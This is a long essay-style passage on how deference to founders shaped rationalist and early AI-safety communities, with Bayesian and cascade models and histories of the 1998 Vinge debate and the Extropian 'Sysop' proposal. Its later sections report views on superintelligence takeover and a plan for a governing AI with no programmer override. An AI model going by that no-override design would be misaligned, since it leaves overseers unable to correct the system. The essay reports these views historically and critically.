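*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published on 14 December, is the most precise of the essays. Yudkowsky imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who make equally surprising claims about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to believe the geologist. If both then give equally good, full technical arguments and the references check out, the geologist has at most a slight advantage.

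Yudkowsky uses probability theory to explain why. In his example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night, meaning that learning it is also night doesn't change the estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

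Yudkowsky thought that expert belief works in much the same way. The truth of a claim tends to produce evidence for it, and the evidence persuades the expert. Take again a claim H, the founder's reasons R, and the fact F that the founder believes H. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(H | R and F) = P(H | R) × P(F | R and H) / P(F | R)

If the truth of H affects the founder's belief only through R, then P(F | R and H) is the same as P(F | R). The two cancel, which leaves:

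P(H | R and F) = P(H | R)

Deference is the difference between the two sides of that equation, so a reader who knows all the reasons and can follow them should not defer. Yet in the essay itself, Yudkowsky supplied only half of the technical demonstration and told readers to take the rest on his authority or look it up.

The mathematics is correct, but people may not often know all the reasons. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to judge it, and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed. He had already written that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. He still thought people lean too heavily on authority when they can partly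 evaluate the arguments, and would do better to err in the other direction.

*Epistemic deference*, a note on Issa Rice's website, sets an even higher standard. To know the "full story", a person would also need to understand the reasoning behind other people's positions. Someone who had read everything Yudkowsky wrote about AI but nothing by his critics would be far from meeting that standard.

In a second invented example, the founder has published only some of their reasons for believing H. A reader who has gone through everything published puts H at 50%. Given the unpublished reasons, the founder would believe H with probability 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false. Learning that the founder believes H doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, so the reader should now put H at 67%. This 17-point increase is deference, and it is rational. But if the founder's probabilities of believing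 H were 90% and 80%, the reader should move only to 53%. How much the reader should defer depends on how readily the founder would have rejected H if it were false.

Yudkowsky named global warming as one subject where his advice fails. So many different observations bear on it, he wrote in the comments, that a person who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority. The strategic questions about AI are more like global warming than algebra, because they involve economics, politics, philosophy and computer science, and no single proof settles them. In 2007 there was also no large body of independent experts to consult about them, as there was for climate science. A reader of Overcoming Bias could check what Yudkowsky said about Bayes' theorem in a textbook, but no textbook covered how a small team should save the world. Being right about Bayes'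 theorem may well have made him more believable on strategy.

### Deference among people who disapprove of it

A group that looks down on deference may defer less, or it may just stop admitting it. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He couldn't tell whether long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense, and since they were mostly nonconformists, they "wouldn't admit to worshipping me even if they were". He was somewhat reassured to find that Paul Graham, an investor and popular essayist who started the forum Hacker News, was also accused of leading a cult, even though Graham asked for no donations and wasn't trying to save the world. Yudkowsky concluded that nonconformists in groups are uncomfortable with strong admiration for anyone. He thought the most cultish behaviour on Graham's forum was people showing off how willing they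 were to disagree with Graham.

Some of the replies are unusually frank. One reader agreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything and felt an urge to "diversify", as an investor would. This reader knew that people who share all of a charismatic leader's beliefs and keep praising the leader's insight are usually followers, and could not find a way to prove otherwise about themselves. Another was working through the books Yudkowsky had read, including science fiction, in the hope of becoming as smart as he was. Neither reply shows that readers in general deferred, but both show why the archives are hard to interpret. Readers like these had good reason to present Yudkowsky's arguments as their own and to pick a few harmless disagreements to display.

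It is also easy to dissent from outsiders while agreeing with one's own group. Yudkowsky's main example of lonely courage was cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Defending cryonics takes courage at a family dinner, but much less on a forum full of former Extropians. Hanson warned of this danger in a passage reproduced by Econlib, an economics site, calling it "EVIL" to enjoy sharing with one's friends a belief that most people reject. The Econlib blogger wondered whether Hanson should then stop holding Overcoming Bias meet-ups.

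Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said that Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, supply the raw material for a cult. The magazine says the essays implicitly promise that readers who learn to think better can join a small elite that shapes the future of humanity. It also reports that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading such a group and has kept his distance from community-building. That fits Ngo's side of the argument, since a founder who stays out of community-building has to rely on his writing for influence. Yudkowsky is also an example of someone who holds idea authority without much owner power.

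The norm against deference probably did some good even where people still deferred. Readers of these essays considered "Yudkowsky thinks so" a poor argument, so anyone who had taken a belief from him needed reasons to defend it in public, and critics could attack those reasons. This benefit was limited because the reasons easiest to find were usually his own.

A cleaner test came in 2022, when Yudkowsky published a post saying that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and should aim to "die with dignity". Garfinkel pointed out that the post caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. The stir doesn't show that readers changed their minds, and Garfinkel did not count how many revised their estimates. Those who did may have had good reason, because it is informative when someone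 gives up on a problem after working on it for twenty years. But they were moved by Yudkowsky's own despair, which an anonymous post could not have conveyed.

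## The view that deference is unavoidable and should be declared

Dai thinks people gave Yudkowsky too much weight, and Ngo thinks most careful people should give him more. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, partly agrees with both. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI, but thinks that deferring to him did real damage. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he proposes that people keep deferring where they have to and say that they are doing it.

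He starts from the number of questions a person has to answer, such as whether a vaccine is safe, what tariffs would do to the economy, and how hard it is to build a safe AI. A person can become an expert on only a few of these questions, so everyone takes most of their opinions from other people.

Deference becomes a problem when people hide it. Benson-Tilsen works on reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to influence a child's genes, and he often meets people who dislike the idea. They raise an objection, he answers it, and they stay uncomfortable until they think of another. He suspects that many of them oppose it because other people do, which he thinks is often the right policy on a moral question one hasn't considered. But these people feel they ought to have deep convictions of their own, so they make up reasons. An observer then sees many people objecting on different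 grounds, when they may all have borrowed the same opinion. He admits that he can't tell whether any given person is doing this, since some may have a sound intuition that they can't yet put into words.

### What the decision theorist should have said

Benson-Tilsen did this himself. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he said a better theory would show what kinds of agent are possible, then which of them would keep their values if they could rewrite themselves, and then how to set the values of an AI. He still thinks this explanation was true and useful. But he was working on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky was, and anyone who heard only the explanation would have counted him as another person who had surveyed the options and chosen technical research.

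He thinks many people chose this way, and that the field therefore put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning persuading everyone not to build dangerous AI. He calls this "a distributed correlated failure, caused by deference".

The evidence for that cause is weak. Even the answer he wishes he had given mentions his own interest in the subject and his knowledge of mathematics, alongside Yudkowsky. A field that attracts people who like mathematics will lean towards technical work whoever founded it. MIRI's recent turn to governance and publicity suggests that the organisation now wants a different balance, but it doesn't show why the old balance lasted so long.

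His remedy doesn't depend on settling this. If people had kept saying "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", others could have argued with Yudkowsky's view instead of with what everyone seemed to think. They could also have checked whether he held it. This would have helped the commenter who believed that Yudkowsky favoured intelligence amplification, when Yudkowsky had written against it. In *Dangers of deference*, written in 2022 and posted under the name TsviBT, Benson-Tilsen had already warned that people guess at a leader's beliefs from how the leader behaves and then adopt the guess. *Testimonial Norms*, a mathematical study of trust among scientists, finds that the choice of rule about whom to believe makes a difference only when messages get distorted in this way. When messages arrive intact, most rules lead the scientists to the truth at roughly the same speed.

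### How to defer openly

A follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, suggests habits for declaring deference. One is to name the source of an idea when repeating it, so that a listener who hears the idea from three people can tell whether they all got it from the same source. Another is to distinguish one's own ideas from borrowed ones. Instead of "AI alignment is hard", a person might say that every expert whose writing makes sense to them thinks so, but that they haven't tried it themselves. A third is to report both the probability one held before hearing other people's views and the revised one.

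Benson-Tilsen also tries to explain why people pretend. Some communities expect anyone who states a belief to defend it in debate or give it up. A person with a borrowed belief can't defend it but may have good reason to keep it, so the rule encourages bluffing. He suggests that such a person should send the challenger to whoever they are relying on, and say what would make them stop relying on that person. Leaders would then bear most of the duty to debate. Readers of Overcoming Bias were under this pressure because they had learned from Yudkowsky's own essays to look down on arguments from authority.

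A commenter worried that a community would lose something if people stopped offering the best arguments for what they believe. Benson-Tilsen replied that people should give both the cause of their belief and the best argument for it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt had made a related case three years earlier in *Deferring* (2022). He distinguishes deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring because a job or social agreement requires it. He approves of both, but thinks each goes wrong more easily when not everyone involved knows it is happening. Someone who forgets that a belief was borrowed may not notice when they have learned enough to question it. An employee may accept the boss's plan as a working assumption and end up believing it. Juniors have a motive to present borrowed views as their own, because prominent people like to find that others have reached their views independently.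 In a long chain of borrowing, nobody can tell how many people worked the view out for themselves, and if the first person changes their mind, the last people in the chain take a long time to hear of it.

Such deference seems common in the neighbouring effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by careful reasoning. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) reported often talking with heavily involved members who had deferred on their choice of cause or career without looking into it.

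Cotton-Barratt puts much of the responsibility on the people whom others follow. He also thinks that groups reluctant to ask openly for obedience tend to press for agreement instead, which coordinates people less well and harms their thinking more. He would rather people work on a plan they only half believe in and be free to say so. By that standard, the Extropians' old rule against debating the basics was half right, because it stated the list's assumptions up front but also discouraged newcomers from disputing them.

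He recommends deferring when starting to learn a subject that has agreed measures of progress, and he deliberately leaves out subjects that don't have them yet. His recommendation therefore doesn't cover the early AI safety forums, since the study of Friendly AI had no such measures in 2005.

### Dai's objection

Dai thought decision theory was a bad example of unavoidable deference, because career researchers could have studied the strategy first. He wanted to know whether the reason they hadn't was youth, human nature, or a salary from an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded.

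Benson-Tilsen said that youth and human nature had both played a part. He had taken the salary as a reason to defer less. He also said he had told dozens of newcomers, roughly between 2016 and 2019, to stop trying so hard to defer. Elsewhere he admitted this mostly failed. People went round workshops asking established researchers what was important, and he never found a way to show them that they were copying a consensus.

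Benson-Tilsen thought Dai kept attributing to him a view he had disowned, and Dai conceded that he had partly misread the post. Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts, which LessWrong allows authors to do, though he later withdrew his harshest description of Dai's reading.

Dai's complaint also shows a limit of declaring deference. Critics of MIRI's plan already knew whose plan it was, and Dai had put his objections to Yudkowsky directly, so declaring deference would have done little to help critics direct their objections. It would have been more useful to newcomers and donors, who had to judge how many people had examined the plan and found it good.

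### How much agreement is worth

A reader of *Dangers of deference* compared deference to a forecasting tournament in which everybody copies the person who looked best at the start. A standard formula shows how much information such a tournament loses. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. If each person's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is:

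σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If fifty people's errors come half from a shared source and half from themselves, then r = 0.5 and the group is worth 50/25.5, or about two independent people. Adding more people barely helps, because *m*, the equivalent number of independent people, can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Even at r = 0.1, fifty people are worth only eight or nine independent ones.

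Nobody seems to have estimated *r* for SL4 or LessWrong, so the formula can't show how much their members overcounted their own agreement. The formula also doesn't distinguish between causes of correlated errors. Fifty people with the same education and the same taste in science fiction could have a high *r* without deferring to anybody, so they would have no deference to declare.

Declaring a debt to Yudkowsky doesn't lower *r* either. It lets listeners estimate *r*, so that they stop treating two opinions as fifty.

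### How a sensible group settles on a mistake

Economists have a model of how such agreement can form among people who all reason well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on this model.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each member of a group has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They speak in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Anyone whose own evidence exactly offsets what they infer from the earlier verdicts goes by their own evidence.

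The first speaker reports what their evidence suggests. If the second speaker's evidence agrees, they say the same thing. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, and the second speaker follows their own. The first two verdicts therefore reveal two pieces of evidence, with three possible results:

- both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
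- they disagree, with probability 0.42

If they disagree, the third speaker is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. If they agree, the third speaker has two pieces of evidence on one side and at most one on the other, and should go along with the first two whatever their own evidence suggests. Their verdict then reveals nothing, so the fourth speaker faces the same choice and also goes along, as does everyone after that. This is an information cascade. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is:

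0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

In a cascade, the group is wrong about 15.5% of the time, however many people speak. If five people voted in secret, the majority would be wrong 16.3% of the time, so a cascade of a thousand people is about as reliable as a secret vote of five. With twenty-five secret votes, the majority would be wrong 1.7% of the time.

The rule for undecided people matters a lot. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues present first, undecided people toss a coin. The second speaker therefore sometimes repeats the first speaker's verdict against their own evidence, and the third can't tell when this has happened. The group ends up wrong 24.7% of the time, compared with 30% for one person alone.

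The review also covers what it calls fashion leaders, people thought to have better private information than others. If the first speaker is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second speaker should follow the first even when their own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after them. The whole group then relies on one piece of evidence and is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when nobody had an advantage. A founder who always spoke first would have to be right about 84.5% of the time to make up for the evidence that their followers never reveal. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old defence against this problem. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

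In this model, merely announcing deference changes nothing. Everybody already knows that the third speaker is following the first two, and the group still goes wrong 15.5% of the time because the third speaker never reveals their evidence. Benson-Tilsen's advice to report one's original probability would help much more, because if every speaker revealed their evidence along with their verdict, a large enough group would almost certainly reach the truth.

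Real people are less careful than the ones in the model, which makes it more useful for them to say plainly when they are deferring. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) surveys the experiments and reports that laboratory groups waste information much as the theory predicts. Subjects also often fail to see that they should ignore verdicts from late in a cascade. They might do better if the late speakers said that they were only following. Some subjects stick to their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should follow the group, which helps the people who speak after them.

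The model fits the AI safety forums badly in one respect, because a cascade should be fragile and Yudkowsky's programme survived years of public criticism. A cascade rests on so little evidence that one new piece of public evidence against the consensus would free the next doubter to follow their own view. The programme's supporters may have had much better grounds than a cascade provides, or they may have judged the criticism weak. Social pressure may also have sustained their support, since conformity lasts much longer in models where dissenters are penalised. And in one of the experiments that Zollman describes, subjects did not always act on evidence strong enough to break a cascade.

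### Whether a community can talk too much

Cascades concern how people pool evidence they already have. Researchers also have to decide what to investigate next, and a group that gives up on an idea stops collecting the evidence that might have shown it was right. Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* models this.

His model resembles a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old one is known to succeed half the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether its rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and revises that opinion using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If they all go back to the old drug, they learn nothing more about the new one and stay wrong permanently.

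Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to agree but reached the right answer more often. An unlucky run of results can lead everyone in a fully connected group to abandon the new drug, while in a ring only a few people see those results and others go on testing. Zollman later showed that stubbornness can have the same effect, because when doctors start with strong opinions, some keep testing the new drug long enough for the group to find the right answer.

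Other philosophers took these results as a warning about scientific authority, until *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug succeeded 51% of the time, and gone at 52.5%. With a hundred doctors and the original success rate of 50.1%, the ring was right in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group 20. Limiting communication helps only when the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart.

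Early AI safety looks like such a case. A few dozen people were comparing strategies with almost no data, and a mailing list is a fully connected network, since every message goes to every subscriber. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which version of the model. They also think there are better solutions than keeping people from seeing each other's results. A group can demand more evidence before it drops an idea, or have some members keep exploring the less popular option. On this account, Dai helped the community by continuing to argue for intelligence amplification, whether or not he was right.

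Founders also have far more readers than anyone else. In models where people repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they listen to, the best-connected members pull the group towards their initial opinions. Two experiments that Zollman cites found the same effect in real groups. This does no harm if the best-connected people are also the most reliable, but if everyone is equally reliable, a group does better when everyone has the same number of connections.

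### Missing reasons

People in these models exchange verdicts, probabilities or test results, whereas members of the Extropians list and SL4 sent each other arguments, often thousands of words long. The bandit models, which include Zollman's model of doctors, contain only "a very limited notion of 'argument'", according to *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023).

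This omission probably makes the forums look worse than they were. A reader who follows an argument and checks it has seen the evidence behind the verdict, which the third speaker in a cascade has not. If Yudkowsky's readers had checked his arguments, his head start would have done much less harm than the fashion-leader figures suggest. But they would all have been checking the same arguments, so careful readers could all have missed the same subtle flaw. Their judgments would then be correlated even though no one had deferred.

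Some newer models do include reasons. In one that Zollman describes, whether communication helps depends partly on whether researchers will share arguments against their own position. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), each simulated scientist compares two whole theories of burning. The eighteenth-century theory says that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and the modern one says that they take up oxygen. Eight scientists measure the gas taken up in burning, and eight measure the change in mass.

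When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favour phlogiston and the mass group oxygen, and they stayed divided even as they kept talking. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The gas group corrected its mistake through deference, giving weight to the other group's confidence without seeing its measurements. The result also suggests how a busy forum can leave its main assumption unexamined. A long thread on how to design a Friendly AI could improve everyone's ideas about the design without addressing whether a small team should try to build one.

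Even these scientists get their two theories from the modeller, as the doctors get their two drugs. Nobody in the models decides what the options are, so none of the models covers idea authority. Benson-Tilsen's regret about 2016 is largely about idea authority. He took his choice of question from Yudkowsky, but he doesn't say that Yudkowsky led him to a false belief about decision theory.

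## Did debate differ on a list with many authorities? Extropians in 1998

No one person supplied the questions on the Extropians mailing list, unlike on SL4, where Yudkowsky later did. Its members in 1998 included an economist, a cryptographer, philosophers and science fiction writers, and they rarely stayed on one question long enough to settle it. That September Robin Hanson tried to change this by organising two weeks of argument about the opinions of one respected outsider, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose name people most associated with the word "Singularity".

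Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, wrote that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to examine the idea critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including More, Bostrom, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, and Yudkowsky, then a teenager. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler were invited but did not comment. Vinge answered the comments, and on 6 September the discussion moved to the list, where anyone could join.

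### What Vinge claimed and what he gave up

In a 1993 essay Vinge had predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought the change might take only a month or two. He argued by analogy that humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die, and that machines that did so faster still would speed up progress again. Vinge called the world after that "unknowable", because people would understand their successors about as well as a goldfish understands people.

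Most early criticism was about this last claim. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not drop a goal just because the goal was silly. He could imagine one devoted to turning the universe into park benches, but he couldn't see why anyone would build it.

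Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so they should be able to learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Finney similarly argued that a butterfly knows nothing of human society but, by avoiding large animals, predicts humans well enough for its own needs.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive reply to Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he said that a more level-headed view had grown more plausible to him over the past five or ten years, and he was willing to settle for "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson (1998) accepted this in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, although he noticed that Vinge still liked the word "unknowable". The critics' arguments had led the most eminent person in the discussion to weaken a famous claim.

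Vinge gave them much less on the speed of change, which Hanson now called the central issue. Hanson said most thoughtful people would accept that enormous changes could happen over a billion years, but Vinge expected them within a few years. Hanson argued that history doesn't fit the idea that progress depends on how fast the available processors run. Economic growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth.

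Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything smarter. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and cognitive scientists have not used theirs to make themselves superhuman. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change the world. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Vinge replied on 16 September with a list of scenarios in order of likelihood. The first was a very hard takeoff, and the second was no Singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. He gave no new argument for the order and called betting on it foolish. Hanson answered "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed he was not willing to defend. That may be a little harsh, since Vinge had warned that teaching might make his replies slow or brief, as Hanson (1998) told the list in *Vinge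 Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

### The cost of arguing about one man's opinions

Hanson's format also kept a good argument out of the discussion. *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument* (Bostrom, 1998) described a route to a Singularity that did not require solving the software problem of AI. With advanced nanotechnology, people could scan human brains into computers and run the copies at very high speed. Hanson didn't respond to this argument, on the grounds that Vinge had explicitly disavowed it. Finney then pointed out that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the Singularity seems to come from people merging into a group mind, without advanced AI. A few days later, Vinge said that he had not dismissed Bostrom's scenario.

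Hanson used Vinge's opinions, as he understood them, to decide which arguments deserved an answer, even though he disagreed with most of Vinge's views about the future. This is idea authority without any deference in belief, and in this case Vinge hadn't asked for it.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, so Vinge's opinions were irrelevant. "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity", Yudkowsky wrote. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, and wanted people to argue about specific AI designs and measurable trends in technology.

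This was good advice, but Yudkowsky found it hard to follow when Hanson asked for his reasons. Yudkowsky had said that the valid reasons could be understood only with technical knowledge. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson replied that he had enough technical background to understand whatever Yudkowsky could offer, and went to look on Yudkowsky's website.

The most technical argument about timing that Hanson could find there concerned computer speeds, which were doubling about every two years. Suppose computers as clever as humans take over the work of improving computers. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

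2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing power is infinite. Hanson objected that more thinking had never sped up hardware in this way. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without making computers improve three times as fast, and he doubted that twice as many hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. In his earlier comment he had also argued that engineers' tasks get harder as the easy improvements run out. One can add this to the sum. If each doubling takes *k* times as much thought as the one before, the total is:

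2 × (1 + k/2 + (k/2)² + …)

When *k* is 1, this is Yudkowsky's four years, and when *k* is 1.5, it is eight. When *k* is 2, every doubling still takes two years and there is no explosion. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on *k*, which neither man had estimated, although Hanson did ask the list for figures on how many people had worked on computer hardware over the years.

Yudkowsky answered that the passage was only an illustration. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed things up. He said he had only an amateur's grasp of the first two, but Drexler had assured him that fast hardware was possible, and Drexler "has a Ph.D. in nanotechnology and understands all the molecular physics". Yudkowsky was declaring his deference openly, as Benson-Tilsen would later recommend.

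On AI, Yudkowsky relied on his own authority. He thought that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He wrote that he believed this "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Nobody could check that, and it didn't persuade Hanson, whose paper from that June put a switch to very fast growth about 150 years away, according to the abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

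Still, status mattered little in these exchanges. Hanson wrote a detailed reply to the website of Yudkowsky, who was a teenager. Yudkowsky treated the doubts of Max More, the list's chief founder, like anyone else's. In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay on his website, he called them the best objection raised, because cognitive science could answer them, but he disagreed with them.

Yudkowsky's comment declared that the Singularity was both certain and good, and that his first allegiance was to it and not to humanity. If superintelligences exterminated people, he wrote, they would have reasons that the victims would accept if they were clever enough. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the piece, which made him warier of Yudkowsky than the critics were. He noted that many successful ideologies have included the claim that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was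 true.

No participant seems to have changed sides on speed. Near the end, Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each expert sees the Singularity in terms of his own field and trusts that field above all others. It ends, "And they are still debating." He and Hanson were still debating the question on Overcoming Bias ten years later.

The surviving record may make the list's debate look better than it was. Hanson chose the fifteen posts to preserve, four of them his own, and he is unlikely to have kept dull ones. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints comments by eight of the thirteen participants but leaves out Yudkowsky's, so its readers see mostly sceptical views.

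### The argument over the Sysop

Yudkowsky's next large proposal was more political. He expected advanced nanotechnology to let almost anyone kill everyone else, so he thought a single superintelligence should control the physical world closely enough to stop people from harming each other. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network.

In March 2000 a member, D. den Otter, asked Yudkowsky, "Who monitors the Sysop?" Den Otter wanted to upload his own mind and look after himself. He asked how members would react if a government proposed to fit everyone with a chip that corrected their behaviour, and why extra intelligence should make such a scheme acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that human governments fail because evolution made humans corruptible, and that an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot to lust after women.

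He had considered giving the programmers a way to override the Sysop but decided against it, because he thought the social anxiety caused by planning for an override would do more harm than not having one. "We'll just have to get it right the first time", he wrote, meaning that the design should tolerate flaws rather than be free of them.

Yudkowsky also had a better argument, which began with a thousand people uploading themselves and becoming superintelligent. If attack were easier than defence, they would fight until one of them owned the solar system. But nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much matter, so each would do better to accept an equal share and a guarantee of safety. None of them could trust another to enforce the deal, so they would have to build something like a Sysop anyway. Two weeks later den Otter conceded part of this, in a passage Yudkowsky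 quoted. He wrote that if nanotechnology came easily and soon became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than upgrading humans, then the plan made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race". Yudkowsky replied that this was the situation.

That September, Eugene Leitl, another regular, pressed Yudkowsky to explain how one piece of code could predict what another would do, and how a single mind could govern places light-years apart. Yudkowsky said he needed no formal predictions, just as one can tell a skyscraper from a hut without a formal definition of either. When Leitl told him to "show us the money", Yudkowsky lost his temper and said he had no duty to convince Leitl of anything. Other members proposed putting the same powers under the control of markets and reputations, but Yudkowsky thought this was too much power for any group of humans.

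The most thorough criticism came from Sandberg in August 2001. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who rules badly because he can't know what everybody wants. To know that, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the whole of society, and grow whenever anything in society became more complex. Either growth would stop, or society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

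Sandberg also thought some threats are undecidable, meaning no finite computation can show whether they are dangerous. A Sysop would have to either let some dangers through or forbid everything it couldn't clear, which would confine humanity to a small set of safe options. He preferred a messy, spread-out society in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures. Above all, he disliked hearing that the only alternative to the Sysop was global death, because that claim made the question sound settled.

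Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute answered nearly every point. He compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which rules some things out without limiting what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop could spread copies of itself, remember what it had already checked, and simulate any threat smaller than itself. Simulation doesn't solve Sandberg's problem, because a program can run harmlessly for any length of time before it does harm. But Atkins was right to complain that Sandberg hadn't shown a messy future to be any safer.

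Atkins mentioned that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now spoke of a "Transition Guide". In December 2001 Yudkowsky publicly dropped the idea, writing "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked", after Robert Bradbury, another member, complained about depending on favours from an "overlord". Yudkowsky said he was giving up because he couldn't explain the scenario to a substantial minority of people, "including Extropian Elders". He thought they kept picturing a tribal chief.

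Yudkowsky conceded nothing about the scenario. On the same day he reposted a message in which he blamed the objections on a human "phobia of minds" and described the Sysop as a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence might choose, not a decision for him to make. Such a phobia may explain Bradbury's reaction, but Sandberg's argument about information doesn't depend on picturing a chief. The critics had changed what Yudkowsky and his institute said in public, but there is no sign that they changed his beliefs. This makes the episode a poor example of error correction, although it does show that senior Extropians had enough standing to make him drop a subject.

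### What the list took for granted

People who already distrusted central control readily objected to the Sysop. In January 2001 Charlie Stross, later a well-known science fiction writer, tried to list ideas that every member could accept. He included the ideas that forcing others to live as one sees fit is wrong, that progress is possible, and that central control usually works less well than distributed control. Burch, by then vice-president of the Extropy Institute, agreed "100%".

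Visitors described much the same outlook. In *The Tomorrow People*, an *Observer* cover story, McClellan (1995) found libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Goertzel (2000) wrote in *The Extropian Creed* of people who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible.

The libertarian half of this outlook, unlike the enthusiasm for technology, helped the list criticise Yudkowsky, since den Otter's example of the government chip only persuades readers who hate the idea. Commenters in 1998 mostly argued about whether a Singularity would happen, how fast, and how much anyone could know about it, and said little about whether people should try to prevent it. In 2000, den Otter and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI's motives were a coin flip and that it might wipe everyone out. Yudkowsky still wanted to develop a Sysop as fast as possible and switch it on at once.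 Den Otter asked him to delay only the final steps, until it was clear that uploading had failed.

People who disliked advanced technology had little reason to subscribe, which could explain this without any deference to More. But the founders had helped to decide who would feel at home there. In early 2001 More said that at first they had mainly pointed out the good possibilities, partly because somebody had to. He said that they were now examining the risks more deeply, and that he wouldn't apologise for his optimism.

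In March, Stross wrote that the list needed critics. Yudkowsky replied by naming one member he found useful and dismissed the opponents of technology then in the news as people panicking over the basics. Sandberg considered those opponents more intelligent than Yudkowsky did, but he too wanted critics who shared some philosophical ground with the list. In August, Yudkowsky proposed asking clueless critics to stop posting and then removing them by force. In the same message, he said he couldn't think of any smart member who agreed with the whole Extropian worldview, except More, who "technically defines the standard".

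Members felt free to oppose More on how he ran the list. In November 2000 he began requiring newcomers to give a real name and telephone number before posting, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would kill the list. More called the rule temporary and invited other suggestions.

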